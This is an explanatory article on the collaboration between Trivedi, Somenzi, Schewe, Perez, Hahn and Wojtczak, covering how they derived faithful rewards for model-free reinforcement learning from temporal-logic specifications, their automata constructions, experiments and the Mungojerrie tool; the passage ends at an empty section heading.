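# Trivedi, Somenzi, Schewe, Perez, Hahn and Wojtczak: a collaboration on reinforcement learning from temporal specifications

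## Who are the six researchers, and how did they come to work together?

Ashutosh Trivedi, Fabio Somenzi, Sven Schewe, Mateo Perez, Ernst Moritz Hahn and Dominik Wojtczak are computer scientists who have published together since 2018 on reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. When the collaboration began, Trivedi, Somenzi and Perez were at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Schewe, Hahn and Wojtczak were at the University of Liverpool. Perez was an undergraduate, and the other five came from formal verification, the field that tries to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification. In reinforcement learning, someone has to write the rewards, and those rewards may not capture what the designer wants. The group's joint papers apply tools from formal verification to this practical problem.

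### A robot, a goal and a trap

Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a goal region and stay there without ever entering a trap. An obvious reward is one point for every step in the goal region. Learning algorithms commonly discount future rewards, so suppose each point loses 10% of its value for every step it is delayed. The short route to the goal takes two steps but runs past the trap, and the robot falls in one time in five. The long route takes ten steps and is always safe. In this invented example, the short route earns about 6.5 points on average and the long one about 3.5, so an agent that maximises its reward will choose the dangerous route.

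Averaging the points per step, with no discount, fixes this case but not others. The group's first joint paper, *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018), compares two strategies for a task that requires progress again and again. One makes progress every ten steps and never fails. The other can make progress at every step, but half the time it does not meet the requirement at all. At one point per unit of progress, the second can average 0.5 points per step against 0.1 for the first, although the first is plainly better. The alternative is to write the requirement in logic and derive the rewards from it, using a few concepts that recur in all the group's work.

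A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models the robot's movement across the floor as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. The state is the robot's position. In each state the robot picks an action, such as a step north. Its wheels can slip, so the action determines only the probability of each possible next state. A strategy is a rule for picking actions. In *model-free reinforcement learning*, the agent learns a strategy from the rewards it observes, without first estimating the transition probabilities.

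*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a notation for requirements on infinite sequences of events. The robot's task in LTL is (F G goal) ∧ (G ¬trap). F stands for "finally", meaning at some point from now on, and G for "globally", meaning at every point from now on; ¬ is "not" and ∧ is "and". The robot must therefore eventually stay in the goal region forever and never be in the trap. Every LTL formula, including this one, expresses an *omega-regular objective*, which is any requirement on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check.

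The automaton is a small abstract machine that reads the robot's history step by step. For this task it needs only two states, "travelling" and "arrived". It starts in "travelling" and stays there while the robot keeps out of the trap. At any moment it may guess that the robot has arrived for good and move to "arrived". From there, its only transition is for a step inside the goal region, which leads back to "arrived" and counts as accepting. This is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite sequence if some run on it takes accepting transitions infinitely often. If the automaton guesses too early, that run fails when the robot next steps outside the goal, because "arrived" has no transition for that step.

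The *product MDP* combines the robot's world with the automaton. Its states are pairs (s, q), where s is the robot's position and q is the automaton's state, which records how far the robot has followed the specification. If an action leads from s to s′ with some probability, it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after it reads the labels of s. Where the automaton allows several next states, the agent chooses among them. Someone who knows all the probabilities can solve the product directly by finding the parts where the robot can remain forever while taking accepting transitions again and again, and then maximising the chance of reaching one of them. A model-free learner does not know the probabilities and needs rewards. In 2018 the six set out to find rewards for the product MDP that lead such a learner to the strategy most likely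 to meet the specification.

### Oxford, and two papers in 2010

Three of the six, Trivedi, Wojtczak and Hahn, had worked at Oxford years before. The University of Oxford's Quantitative Analysis and Verification group lists them among its former staff and students on its *People* page, but the page gives no dates, and no dated record places all three there at once. According to the University of Liverpool's *Dominik Wojtczak* profile, Wojtczak received his doctorate from Edinburgh at the beginning of 2009, spent that year at the Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in Amsterdam and then went to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. Trivedi received his doctorate from Warwick and held postdoctoral posts at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Ashutosh Trivedi* page. Hahn was a research assistant at Oxford until 31 May 2013, according to the University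 of Oxford's *Ernst Hahn* page. Trivedi and Wojtczak had left by then, since in 2012 Trivedi was already publishing from Pennsylvania and Wojtczak from Liverpool.

The first collaboration within the group was between Trivedi and Wojtczak, who published *Recursive Timed Automata* and *Timed Branching Processes* in 2010. Both papers are listed in Wojtczak's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography. Wojtczak's Edinburgh thesis was on recursive probabilistic models, which describe random processes that can call copies of themselves, as computer programs can. Trivedi's was on timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. Judging by their titles, the joint papers combine the two subjects. An overlap at Oxford around 2010 would explain the collaboration, but Trivedi's years there are not in the public record.

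The first joint paper by all six lists two addresses, Liverpool and Boulder, so Oxford was not a base for the later work.

### Multi-mode systems

Before the group worked on reinforcement learning, a problem about controlling multi-mode systems connected most of its members. A multi-mode system has continuous quantities, such as the temperatures of several rooms, and a finite set of modes, each of which changes those quantities at its own rates. A controller can switch between modes at will. The problem is to decide whether some schedule of switches keeps all the quantities within safe limits for ever, or steers them to a target without crossing those limits.

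*Optimal Scheduling for Constant-Rate Multi-Mode Systems* (2012), by Alur, Trivedi and Wojtczak, illustrates its scheduling problem with air conditioning in two zones of a building. Each zone has a unit with three settings: off, low and high. If the units together draw more than 4 units of power, the price of energy rises tenfold, which rules out three of the nine combinations of settings. Both temperatures have to stay between 65 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit. With both units on low, both temperatures fall by 1 degree per second. With both off, the first rises by 2 degrees per second and the second by 3. With the first unit off and the second on high, the first temperature rises by 2 degrees per second and the second falls by 2. If these three combinations run for times in the ratio 10:4:1, the first temperature changes in proportion to −10 + 8 + 2 and the second to −10 + 12 − 2, so both end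 where they began. A controller that cycles through the combinations quickly enough therefore keeps both temperatures within the permitted range.

By the theorem behind the example, a safe schedule exists from any starting point strictly inside a bounded, convex safe set exactly when there are proportions of time, adding up to one, under which the rates cancel out. The schedule must not require infinitely many switches in a finite time. Finding the proportions is a linear program, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time. But if rules restrict when the controller may enter or leave a mode, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every instance. The paper won the best paper award at HSCC 2012, a conference on hybrid systems, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *List of Publications* for Trivedi.

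Schewe joined this line of work with a paper at the same conference in 2015. He had worked on safety-critical systems as an engineer for the German Navy before entering academia, then took a doctorate at Saarland University in 2008 and moved to Liverpool. In *Bounded-Rate Multi-Mode Systems Based Motion Planning*, Bhave, Jha and colleagues (2014), including Schewe and Trivedi, studied a robot whose movements are imprecise. The controller picks a mode and a duration, and an adversary then picks the actual rate from a bounded set. They proved that the robot can get arbitrarily close to a target exactly when it could reach the target under every fixed selection of extreme rates. The number of such selections grows exponentially. The general problem is co-NP-complete, a strong sign that no fast algorithm covers all cases, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of dimensions is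 fixed.

Trivedi was then at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, where he was an assistant professor from 2012 to 2015. His CV lists his assistant professorship at Boulder as starting in 2017, but a preprint from October 2016 already gives Boulder as his address. Somenzi, who had taught at Boulder since 1989, was a co-author of that preprint.

Two papers on multi-mode systems came out of Boulder in the next two years. *The Reach-Avoid Problem for Constant-Rate Multi-Mode Systems* (Krishna, Kumar and colleagues, including Somenzi and Trivedi, 2017) added obstacles that the robot must avoid. The simple solution from 2012 relied on a convex safe region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, and obstacles make the region non-convex. The problem with obstacles is undecidable in general, but it is decidable if the obstacles are finitely many closed polytopes,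 which are shapes with flat faces that include their boundaries. An algorithm can then cover the free space with finitely many convex cells and look for a path through them.

The other paper, *Almost-Sure Reachability in Stochastic Multi-Mode System* (Somenzi, Touri and Trivedi, 2016), was the preprint of October 2016, which appeared at HSCC in 2018. It replaced the adversary with chance, so that each mode draws its rate from a probability distribution. The controller can steer from anywhere to the neighbourhood of any target, with probability one and without leaving a connected, bounded and open safe region, exactly when for every direction some mode moves that way on average. Of all the multi-mode papers, this one is closest to the later work, because a controller acts, chance determines the result, and the aim is to reach one thing while avoiding another. But using this test requires knowing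 the average rate of every mode, which a reinforcement learner does not know at the start.

The Liverpool researchers also worked on multi-mode systems without Trivedi. In *Optimal Control for Multi-Mode Systems with Discrete Costs*, Mousa, Schewe and Wojtczak (2017) included a cost for each switch between modes as well as for the time spent in a mode. Their exact method for finding an optimal control over a bounded time needs nondeterministic exponential time, far more than the polynomial bound of 2012.

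By 2018, Trivedi had written papers with Wojtczak, with Schewe and with Somenzi. The publication list in Somenzi's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) shows no papers with anyone in Liverpool by then, so Trivedi was the link between the two cities.

### Visits, a fellowship and an undergraduate

A series of grants also supported the collaboration. Schewe's own page, *Sven Schewe*, lists two from before 2018 that brought Trivedi to Liverpool. One was a Liverpool India Fellowship for a visit to study the stochastic control of cyber-physical systems, which are machines controlled by software. The entry is undated, but the fellowship's name suggests that the visit took place during Trivedi's years in Bombay. The other was Energy Efficient Control, a project on circuit design that Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funded from September 2015 to August 2019. Schewe led it at Liverpool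 with Wojtczak as co-investigator, and Trivedi supported it as a visiting researcher. Schewe and Wojtczak were already colleagues by then, as Wojtczak had joined Schewe's earlier project on Markov decision processes and games in June 2013.

Hahn co-wrote none of the multi-mode papers and joined the group by a different route. From November 2017 to October 2019, Hahn held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, a European Union scheme for researchers who move between countries, with Schewe as host in Liverpool. The csauthors.net entry *Ernst Moritz Hahn* lists Saarland and the Institute of Software in Beijing among Hahn's earlier affiliations, without dates. The fellowship project was about systems that behave randomly. According to CORDIS's *Parametrised Verification and Control*, the European Commission's account of the project, engineers often do not know the exact failure rates of components,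 and models can use parameters in place of the missing probabilities. Reinforcement learning also deals with missing probabilities, but it learns from experience instead of using algebra.

The sixth member, Perez, was an undergraduate research advisee of both Trivedi and Somenzi from summer 2018 to spring 2020, according to *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, the page of Trivedi's research group at the University of Colorado Boulder. Perez was also on a student team that worked on a self-driving car under the same two advisers. The first joint paper is dated 3 October 2018, within months of Perez's start and less than a year after Hahn's fellowship began. Perez stayed at Boulder for a doctorate.

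It is hard to establish from outside who contributed what to that paper, because the authors are listed alphabetically, as they are on nearly all the later papers. Their earlier work gives a fair idea of what each could bring. Somenzi's is the most direct match. In 2000 Somenzi and Roderick Bloem published *Efficient Büchi Automata from LTL Formulae*, on translating formulas into automata, which is the first step in the group's method. Between 2008 and 2013 Somenzi worked with a doctoral student on constructing controllers from LTL and omega-regular specifications. Somenzi's group had also built model checkers, programs that automatically test a design against its specification, which the University of Colorado Boulder describes as widely adopted. Schewe worked on automata and games over infinite sequences. Wojtczak knew probabilistic models, and in 2017 had published with Schewe and others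 on MDPs whose objectives combine a long-run condition with a limited supply of energy. Hahn had worked on analysing Markov models, and Trivedi on timed and hybrid systems and the games played on them.

Funding for the subject itself came after the first paper. Somenzi's CV lists two grants as co-principal investigator: $50,000 for 2019–2020, on learning to control safety-critical systems, and $500,000 from the National Science Foundation for 2020–2024. The larger grant's title, "Omega-Regular Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning", is almost the same as the 2018 paper's. According to the grant abstract, reproduced on Grantome, the investigators wanted to translate logic into rewards so that more reward would mean a higher probability of meeting the objective, and so that the rewards would help an algorithm learn quickly and reliably. They also promised an open-source tool.

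Most recently, Trivedi received a Royal Society Wolfson Visiting Fellowship, with Schewe as host, for a project on "correct-by-construction" reinforcement learning for implantable medical devices. The grant runs from October 2024 to September 2026, according to the University of Liverpool's *Sven Schewe* profile.

### The record of joint papers

As of 16 October 2025, dblp listed 16 published papers co-written by all six researchers, not counting preprints: two in 2019, three in 2020, two in 2021, four in 2022, three in 2023 and two in 2024. Fifteen appeared at conferences and workshops and one in a journal. All seven papers up to 2021 appeared at meetings on verification, formal methods and related theory. The group's first paper at a machine-learning conference was at NeurIPS in 2022, and both 2024 papers appeared at general conferences on artificial intelligence.

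The same list has no paper by all six for 2025, but it ends too early to show whether they published together again at the end of that year or in 2026. Somenzi, at least, continued to work on the subject. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, a preprint from May 2025, cites several of the joint papers and is among Somenzi's publications but not Wojtczak's. The lack of a joint paper that year doesn't show that the group had broken up, since Trivedi's fellowship with Schewe still had almost a year to run.

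## How did the group turn a specification into a reward?

The group derived rewards automatically from the specification in its first joint paper, which appeared as a preprint in October 2018 and at TACAS in 2019. Four years earlier, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) had also computed rewards from an automaton, in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. The group gave two examples in which such rewards mislead the learner, and then a construction that avoids both problems.

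### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Sadigh and colleagues translated the LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which has only one possible move for each input. The automaton has one or more pairs, each made up of a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes bad transitions only finitely often and good transitions infinitely often. The user picks a pair, and the agent receives a fixed penalty for each bad transition and a fixed reward for each good one. They claimed that if some strategy meets the specification with probability one, this method finds such a strategy.

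Hahn and colleagues refute the claim with a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in one corner. The two cells next to it are labeled g0 and g1, and the opposite corner is a trap. The action "rest" keeps the robot where it is. The action "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p, or to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The robot must never enter the trap, and it must eventually stay in either g0 or g1 forever. It can easily do this by choosing "go" once and then "rest" forever.

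The Rabin automaton for this task has one pair for g0 and one for g1. Suppose the user picks the pair for g0, and let p be one half. Half the time the robot lands in g1. Resting there would meet the specification, but the robot would be penalised at every step because g1 is bad under this pair. Going again leads to the trap half the time and back to the start otherwise. The trap carries no penalty, since its transitions belong to neither set, so an agent that maximises its reward leaves g1. It ends up in g0 with probability 2/3 and in the trap with probability 1/3. A larger penalty only strengthens the incentive to leave. The pair for g1 has the same problem with the roles of g0 and g1 swapped. For other values of p, the probabilities of success are 1/(2 − p) and 1/(1 + p), both below one. The right pair depends on where the robot lands, but the user has to pick one in advance. The group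 later proved a more general impossibility result for Rabin automata.

An automaton with only one set of good transitions and no bad ones avoids this problem, but rewards can still favour the wrong strategy. In the paper's comparison, a steady strategy is certain to accept at every tenth step, while a gamble has a 0.5 probability of accepting at every step and otherwise never accepts. With one point per acceptance and a discount of 0.9 per step, the steady strategy earns 0.9⁹ + 0.9¹⁹ + …, or about 0.6. The gamble earns half of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which is 5. Raising the discount factor towards 1 does not help, because the gamble still earns at least five times as much. This happens because the reward depends on how often the agent accepts, while the specification only requires that it never stops accepting.

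### The construction

Hahn and colleagues start by translating the specification into a *limit-deterministic Büchi automaton*, which makes no more guesses once it has entered the part containing its accepting transitions. The earlier robot example, with the states "travelling" and "arrived", is such an automaton, since its only guess is when to move to "arrived". Unlike a Rabin automaton, a Büchi automaton has no pairs to choose between. Limit-deterministic Büchi automata can express every omega-regular objective, which fully deterministic ones cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic automata, on the grounds that both Rabin and ordinary Büchi automata cause difficulties in reinforcement learning.

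Not every limit-deterministic automaton is suitable. For example, one automaton for the requirement "a holds forever or b holds forever" can wait while both a and b hold before committing to one of them. Another accepts exactly the same sequences but has to commit at the first step. Suppose both a and b hold at first, and then a coin toss decides which of them continues. The agent always succeeds with the first automaton, but only half the time with the second, because it must choose before the toss. Hahn and colleagues therefore require an automaton whose guesses never reduce the agent's probability of success, a property they later generalised under the name "good-for-MDPs". Suitable automata exist for all omega-regular objectives.

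The next step is the product MDP, in which the automaton's guesses become extra actions that the paper calls "jumps". At each step the agent can act in the world as usual, and at some point it can also make the automaton jump to its accepting part. The agent learns when to guess the same way it learns where to move.

Finally, the construction adds a new final state and a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition now leads to the final state with probability 1 − ζ and continues as before with probability ζ. The agent earns one point for reaching the final state and nothing otherwise, so its expected reward is its probability of getting there.

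A small program tracks the automaton's state while the agent explores, so nobody has to build the product in advance. Whenever the automaton takes an accepting transition, there is a probability of 1 − ζ that the program gives the reward and ends the episode.

A run with n acceptances reaches the final state with probability 1 − ζⁿ, and a run with infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however far apart the acceptances are. The steady strategy therefore scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.5, which are their probabilities of meeting the specification.

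The value of ζ has to be close to 1 so that runs that accept a few times and then stop score low. A run with only three acceptances fails the specification but still scores 1 − ζ³, which is about 0.03 at ζ = 0.99. At ζ = 0.5 it would score 0.875, more than the gamble, even though the gamble succeeds half the time.

### Why a high enough ζ works

The paper's main theorem states that for every finite MDP and every suitable automaton, there is a threshold below 1 for ζ. When ζ is above this threshold, any strategy that maximises the probability of reaching the final state also maximises the probability of meeting the specification. The group later called such a reward scheme *faithful*.

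The proof relies on *end components*, which are sets of states in which the agent can remain forever and can get from any state to any other. The proof only has to cover the finitely many strategies that depend only on the current state of the product. Under any of these, the agent eventually settles in an end component and keeps returning to every state it uses there. If it takes an accepting transition there, it does so infinitely often, so it meets the specification and reaches the final state with probability one. If it takes none, it fails the specification and can no longer reach the final state.

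A strategy's score can therefore exceed its true probability of success only because of acceptances before the agent settles. If f is the expected number of these, the excess is at most (1 − ζ) × f. Since there are finitely many strategies, there is a gap δ between the best probability of success and the next best. Once (1 − ζ) × f is smaller than δ for every strategy, no inferior strategy can score higher than the best one. For example, if the gap is 0.1 and f is never more than 20, any ζ above 0.995 is high enough.

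Both numbers depend on the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not have. The theorem therefore guarantees that a good ζ exists but does not give its value. But if some strategy succeeds with probability one, any ζ between 0 and 1 will do in theory, because only strategies that are certain to succeed score exactly 1.

### The experiments

Hahn and colleagues implemented the construction in a program called Mungojerrie and tested it on 24 models. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and corrects the estimates after every step. The models included two from Sadigh and colleagues (one of them a traffic network), windy grids from a textbook, frozen lakes from OpenAI's Gym collection, and a protocol that stops two processes from using the same resource at once. After training, a model checker used the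 full set of probabilities to compute how likely the learned strategy was to meet its specification, which is a stronger check than the learner's own estimate.

The group reports a suboptimal strategy on only one model, where the probability of success was about 0.01 below the best possible. The learner's estimates of this probability were also close to the true values. On the small frozen lake, for instance, it estimated 0.83 when the true value was 0.823. Larger models did not always take longer. The largest product, with 780,504 states, took less than four seconds, while a grid with two agents and 62,207 product states took about twelve minutes. But the group adjusted the settings from model to model, and on two of the larger grids they raised ζ from its default of 0.99 to 0.9999. They did not run any competing reward scheme for comparison.

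In one small model that shows the effect of ζ, the agent chooses between two chains of states. The first has accepting transitions throughout but ends where no more are possible. The second has none until its end, where the agent can take accepting transitions forever. With ζ close to 0, Q-learning gave the two choices equal values, and the resulting strategy chose between them at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the probability of success jumped from 0.5 to 1. The theorem allows any ζ here because the second chain always succeeds, but in a numerical computation the difference between the two values must also be large enough to detect.

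### Who was first?

In the abstract, the group calls its work "the first solution" for model-free reinforcement learning of omega-regular objectives. However, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening at Oxford had posted a closely related preprint, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, nine months before the group's. In a revised version (2018), they present their algorithm as the first model-free one for learning strategies that satisfy an LTL property. Like the group, they use limit-deterministic Büchi automata and turn the automaton's nondeterministic choices into extra actions.

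The two methods reward the agent differently. The Oxford automaton can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit all of them infinitely often. The agent earns a fixed reward for reaching any set on a list of those it has yet to visit. That set then comes off the list, and once the agent has visited every set, the list resets to include them all.

Hahn and colleagues do not cite the Oxford work in their October 2018 preprint. In the TACAS version, they credit it with avoiding the problems of Rabin automata but add that it "may still produce incorrect results", for the reason that the steady strategy and the gamble illustrate. In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019), Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening write that Hahn and colleagues had "taken up" the Oxford work, concentrated on its model-free aspects and used a different automaton and reward. Hahn and colleagues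 call the method of Sadigh and colleagues model-free, but the Oxford researchers say it relies on estimating the transition probabilities.

Hahn and colleagues are right on the technical point as long as the discount is constant. The Oxford proof treats the expected reward as the probability of success multiplied by a factor that does not depend on the strategy. In the example above, that factor is 0.6 for the steady strategy (0.6 divided by 1) and 10 for the gamble (5 divided by 0.5), so the proof fails. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* mentions an optional discount that applies only when the agent earns a reward, which would fix the problem in the example. But the paper does not pursue this option, and the version that contains it cites work from November 2019, so it was written after the TACAS paper.

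The flaw does not seem to have mattered much in the Oxford experiments. With a constant discount of 0.9, a simulated Mars rover completed its missions in 98 or 99 of 100 trials on two maps. These missions amount to reaching a target safely, so success hardly depends on the frequency of acceptance. The rover also moved through a continuous space, which the theorem of Hahn and colleagues does not cover.

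The Oxford researchers were therefore the first to publish a model-free method based on limit-deterministic automata. The claim by Hahn and colleagues is correct if "solution" means a reward scheme with a correct proof that maximising the reward maximises the probability of success. It is harder to say whether they built on the Oxford work. They took the automaton translation in their preprint from a 2015 paper that Hahn and Schewe wrote with others, so they already had the main component of the method.

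### Earlier rewards

A practical drawback of the construction is that rewards are rare, so the agent can go a long time with no sign that it is doing well. At ζ = 0.99, it needs 100 acceptances on average before it receives its single point of reward. For the steady strategy, this takes about 1,000 steps, or about 100,000 at ζ = 0.9999.

In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues proposed a scheme that gives a reward at every accepting transition, and tested it on two motion-planning problems. The scheme uses two discount factors. After an accepting transition, the agent receives a fixed reward and multiplies all later rewards by γ_B. After any other transition, it receives nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is closer to 1, so waiting reduces later rewards much less than accepting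 does. For the scheme to be correct, γ_B must depend on γ so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0 as γ goes to 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9999, γ_B is 0.99, and each acceptance earns a reward of 1 − γ_B, so that accepting at every step forever is worth 1. The steady strategy is then worth (1 − γ_B)γ⁹/(1 − γ⁹γ_B), or about 0.92, while the gamble is worth 0.5. If both factors were 0.99, the steady strategy would be worth only about 0.1, and the gamble would again be worth more.

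*Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) shows how to get frequent rewards from the six researchers' own construction with a single extra parameter. It first keeps the final state but gives one point for every accepting transition, whether or not the transition leads to that state. Each acceptance ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, so the expected total is the old score divided by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the steady strategy scores 100, the gamble 50 and a run with three acceptances 2.97. Every score grows by the same factor, so the best strategy stays the same and the old theorem still applies.

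They then remove the final state as well. Instead of ending the run at random, they give a reward of 1 for the first acceptance, ζ for the second, ζ² for the third and so on, which in effect discounts the future only when the agent receives a reward. A run with n acceptances receives a total of (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ), and a run with infinitely many receives 1/(1 − ζ). The expected reward is the same as before, because the chance that a run continued past n acceptances in the earlier version was ζⁿ.

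The new scheme is closely related to the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. Q-learning normally applies its own discount γ at every step. Combined with the new scheme, it multiplies later rewards by γ after an ordinary transition and by ζγ after an accepting one, which is the two-discount scheme with γ_B = ζγ. The new scheme makes the role of each factor clearer, since ζ makes the reward faithful to the specification and γ only helps the learning algorithm converge.

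Hahn and colleagues compared the schemes on 11 of their earlier benchmarks, using 207,900 training runs that took more than 100 days of computing time. They treated their single-discount scheme and Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme as the same method, so the results don't compare the two. They also included a simple scheme that gives one point per acceptance with no special discount, though they knew it was not faithful.

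For each scheme and benchmark, they first looked for the fastest settings at which the learner's own estimate was within 5% of the highest value. A user could choose settings this way without knowing the model. They then used the model checker to test whether the resulting strategies came within 1% of the best possible probability of success. The table shows how often those settings failed the test, and the fastest times that passed it on three of the benchmarks.

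| Reward scheme | Failures in 11 benchmarks | 5 × 5 grid | Large frozen lake | Windy grid with random wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final state only (2018) | 6 | 1.56 s | 0.94 s | 52.28 s |
| One point per acceptance, with final state | 7 | 7.34 s | 8.98 s | 56.57 s |
| Single discount | 2 | 0.46 s | 2.08 s | 4.28 s |
| One point per acceptance, not faithful | 0 | 20.69 s | 25.34 s | 67.55 s |

The single-discount scheme was about twelve times as fast as the 2018 scheme on the windy grid, but the 2018 scheme was faster on seven of the 11 benchmarks, mostly by small margins. More clearly, a user who trusts the learner's estimates is less likely to end up with a bad strategy under the single discount. Hahn and colleagues attribute this to its less variable rewards. Giving the learner a point for each acceptance while keeping the final state worked badly with Q-learning, which overestimated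 the value of the best strategy by a factor of up to about 3.5.

The unfaithful scheme's perfect record is misleading. On one benchmark, which resembles the choice between the steady strategy and the gamble, the wrong strategy earns the highest reward. Q-learning found the right one only because it had not yet learned to maximise the reward. The scheme was also slower than the single-discount scheme on all 11 benchmarks.

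The single discount works only with learning software that allows the discount to vary from state to state, whereas the 2018 scheme works with any standard algorithm. *Mungojerrie* (2021), the paper on the group's tool, lists several reward schemes that users can choose from, and users can also add their own.

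## What did the later joint papers add, and what limits appeared?

The 2018 construction needs an automaton whose guesses never lower the agent's chance of success, and the group at first used limit-deterministic Büchi automata. In *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019) defined the wider class of automata that meet this requirement and found that some are easier to learn with than the limit-deterministic ones.

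### Good-for-MDPs automata

An automaton A is *good for MDPs* if two probabilities are equal for every finite MDP M. The first, P(M, A), is the highest probability, over all strategies, that the sequence of events in M meets the specification. The second, P×(M, A), is the highest probability, over all strategies in the product MDP, that A takes accepting transitions infinitely often. P×(M, A) is never higher than P(M, A), because the automaton accepts only sequences that meet the specification.

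An automaton can fail this test even when the specification is trivial. Suppose every sequence of the letters a and b is acceptable, but the automaton has to guess each letter before reading it, and its run ends at the first wrong guess. For any sequence, some run guesses right every time, so the automaton accepts every sequence. If a fair coin picks each letter, P(M, A) is 1. But the chance of n correct guesses in a row is 1/2ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows, so P×(M, A) is 0.

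Nobody can check the equality one MDP at a time, so Hahn and colleagues use a game between two automata, A and B, that accept the same sequences. In each round, the first player picks a letter and a move for B, and the second player picks a move for A on the same letter. The second player wins if A's infinite run is accepting or B's is not. If the second player can always win, A *simulates* B.

Now suppose B is good for MDPs. An agent can follow the best strategy for B and use the winning answers from the game to choose A's moves. The agent can work out these answers as it goes because they depend only on the past, and A accepts whenever B does. Hence P×(M, A) is at least P×(M, B), which equals P(M, A). P×(M, A) also cannot be higher than P(M, A), so the two are equal and A is good for MDPs too.

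Some good automata lose this game. For the requirement "a infinitely often or b infinitely often", one automaton must commit to a letter, and an opponent can wait until it does, then play only the other letter. In a finite MDP, however, the agent eventually settles in an end component and can see which letters recur there before it commits. The group therefore added a version of the game in which the first player must announce when B has settled and what will recur.

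They tried both games on 1,000 random LTL formulas. Spot, a general-purpose translator, produced deterministic automata for 315 of them. Of the other 685 automata, the ordinary game showed that 103 were good for MDPs, and the modified game added another 12. The remaining 570 failed the tests or ran out of time. The 115 successful automata had about 15 states on average, compared with 46 for limit-deterministic automata from a specialised translator. But Spot's automaton was smaller in only about a quarter of these cases, so the lower average is due to a minority of formulas.

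The number of choices can affect learning more than the number of states. An agent begins by choosing at random, and its choices include the automaton's moves. If success takes five correct choices in a row, a random agent succeeds on average once in 32 attempts when each choice has two options, and once in 100,000 when each has ten. A limit-deterministic automaton can offer exponentially many options when it jumps to its accepting part.

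The group's *slim* automata give the agent at most two choices at each step. A slim automaton tracks the set of states that an ordinary Büchi automaton could be in, and the subset that it could have reached through a recent accepting transition. When the subset grows to equal the whole set, the slim automaton takes an accepting transition and empties the subset. The agent can either continue this way or keep only the subset and drop the other states, which also counts as an accepting transition.

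In one test, the agent learned the best strategy with a slim automaton of 275 states but failed with a limit-deterministic one of 7 states at the same settings. In another, the agent removed chocolates from boxes one at a time, and the number left had to stay odd from some point on. The number alternated between odd and even until the agent started picking from an empty box. A three-state automaton could jump at any odd number, which was usually too early. A four-state slim automaton could jump only after two odd numbers in a row, and the agent learned reliably with it. Hahn and colleagues also recommend "forgiving" automata, which let the agent correct a wrong guess, but they had to build these by hand.

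### Other models, and the software

The group also extended the method to other kinds of problem. In *Omega-Regular Decision Processes*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023) let the agent earn rewards by making promises about its future behaviour. In their example, a robot that passes through the dirty part of a laboratory promises to visit a decontamination station before it next enters the clean part. A strategy counts only if it keeps all its promises with probability one. The method turns the promises into a good-for-MDPs automaton and gives keeping them priority over earning rewards. In tests, the construction finished within ten minutes for more than 99% of 10,000 random formulas. Simplification reduced the automata from an average of about 48,000 states to 7.

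| Extension | What changes | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic parity games | An opponent makes some of the choices | With a small enough parameter, maximising the reward maximises the probability of success | *Mungojerrie* |
| Branching MDPs | One process can split into several | The group tested model-free learning and added a linear program that computes reward-maximising strategies | *Mungojerrie* |
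| Lexicographic objectives | The agent has several specifications in order of priority | With suitable parameters, maximising the reward respects that order | *Mungojerrie* |
| Omega-regular decision processes | Rewards can depend on promises | Finding a near-optimal strategy takes polynomial time in the size of the MDP but exponential time in the size of the promise automaton | Hahn and colleagues |

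Many of these experiments ran in Mungojerrie, the group's publicly available software. Users describe a finite MDP or two-player game in PRISM, a standard modelling language, and supply an LTL formula or an automaton. External translators turn formulas into automata, but users who supply their own automaton must make sure it is suitable. Users then choose among eight reward schemes and four learning algorithms. The schemes include the ζ construction, the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues and, for comparison, the unfaithful scheme of Sadigh and colleagues.

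Mungojerrie also has a built-in model checker for testing learned strategies, which is most useful when people can't check them by hand. In a pursuit game on a 6 × 6 grid, for example, it confirmed that the learned strategy was optimal from the starting position.

The experiments in *Mungojerrie* also show how much the results depend on the task. In a task with two robots on a slippery grid and little training, the reward variant that gives one point per acceptance, with the final state, led at some settings to strategies that were certain to succeed, while the 2018 scheme did not. But the same variant had worked badly with Q-learning in the group's 2020 comparison. In a test of automata, an agent with a limit-deterministic automaton and ordinary starting estimates did not find the best strategy within 20,000 episodes, though it would have with enough training.

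### What rewards cannot express

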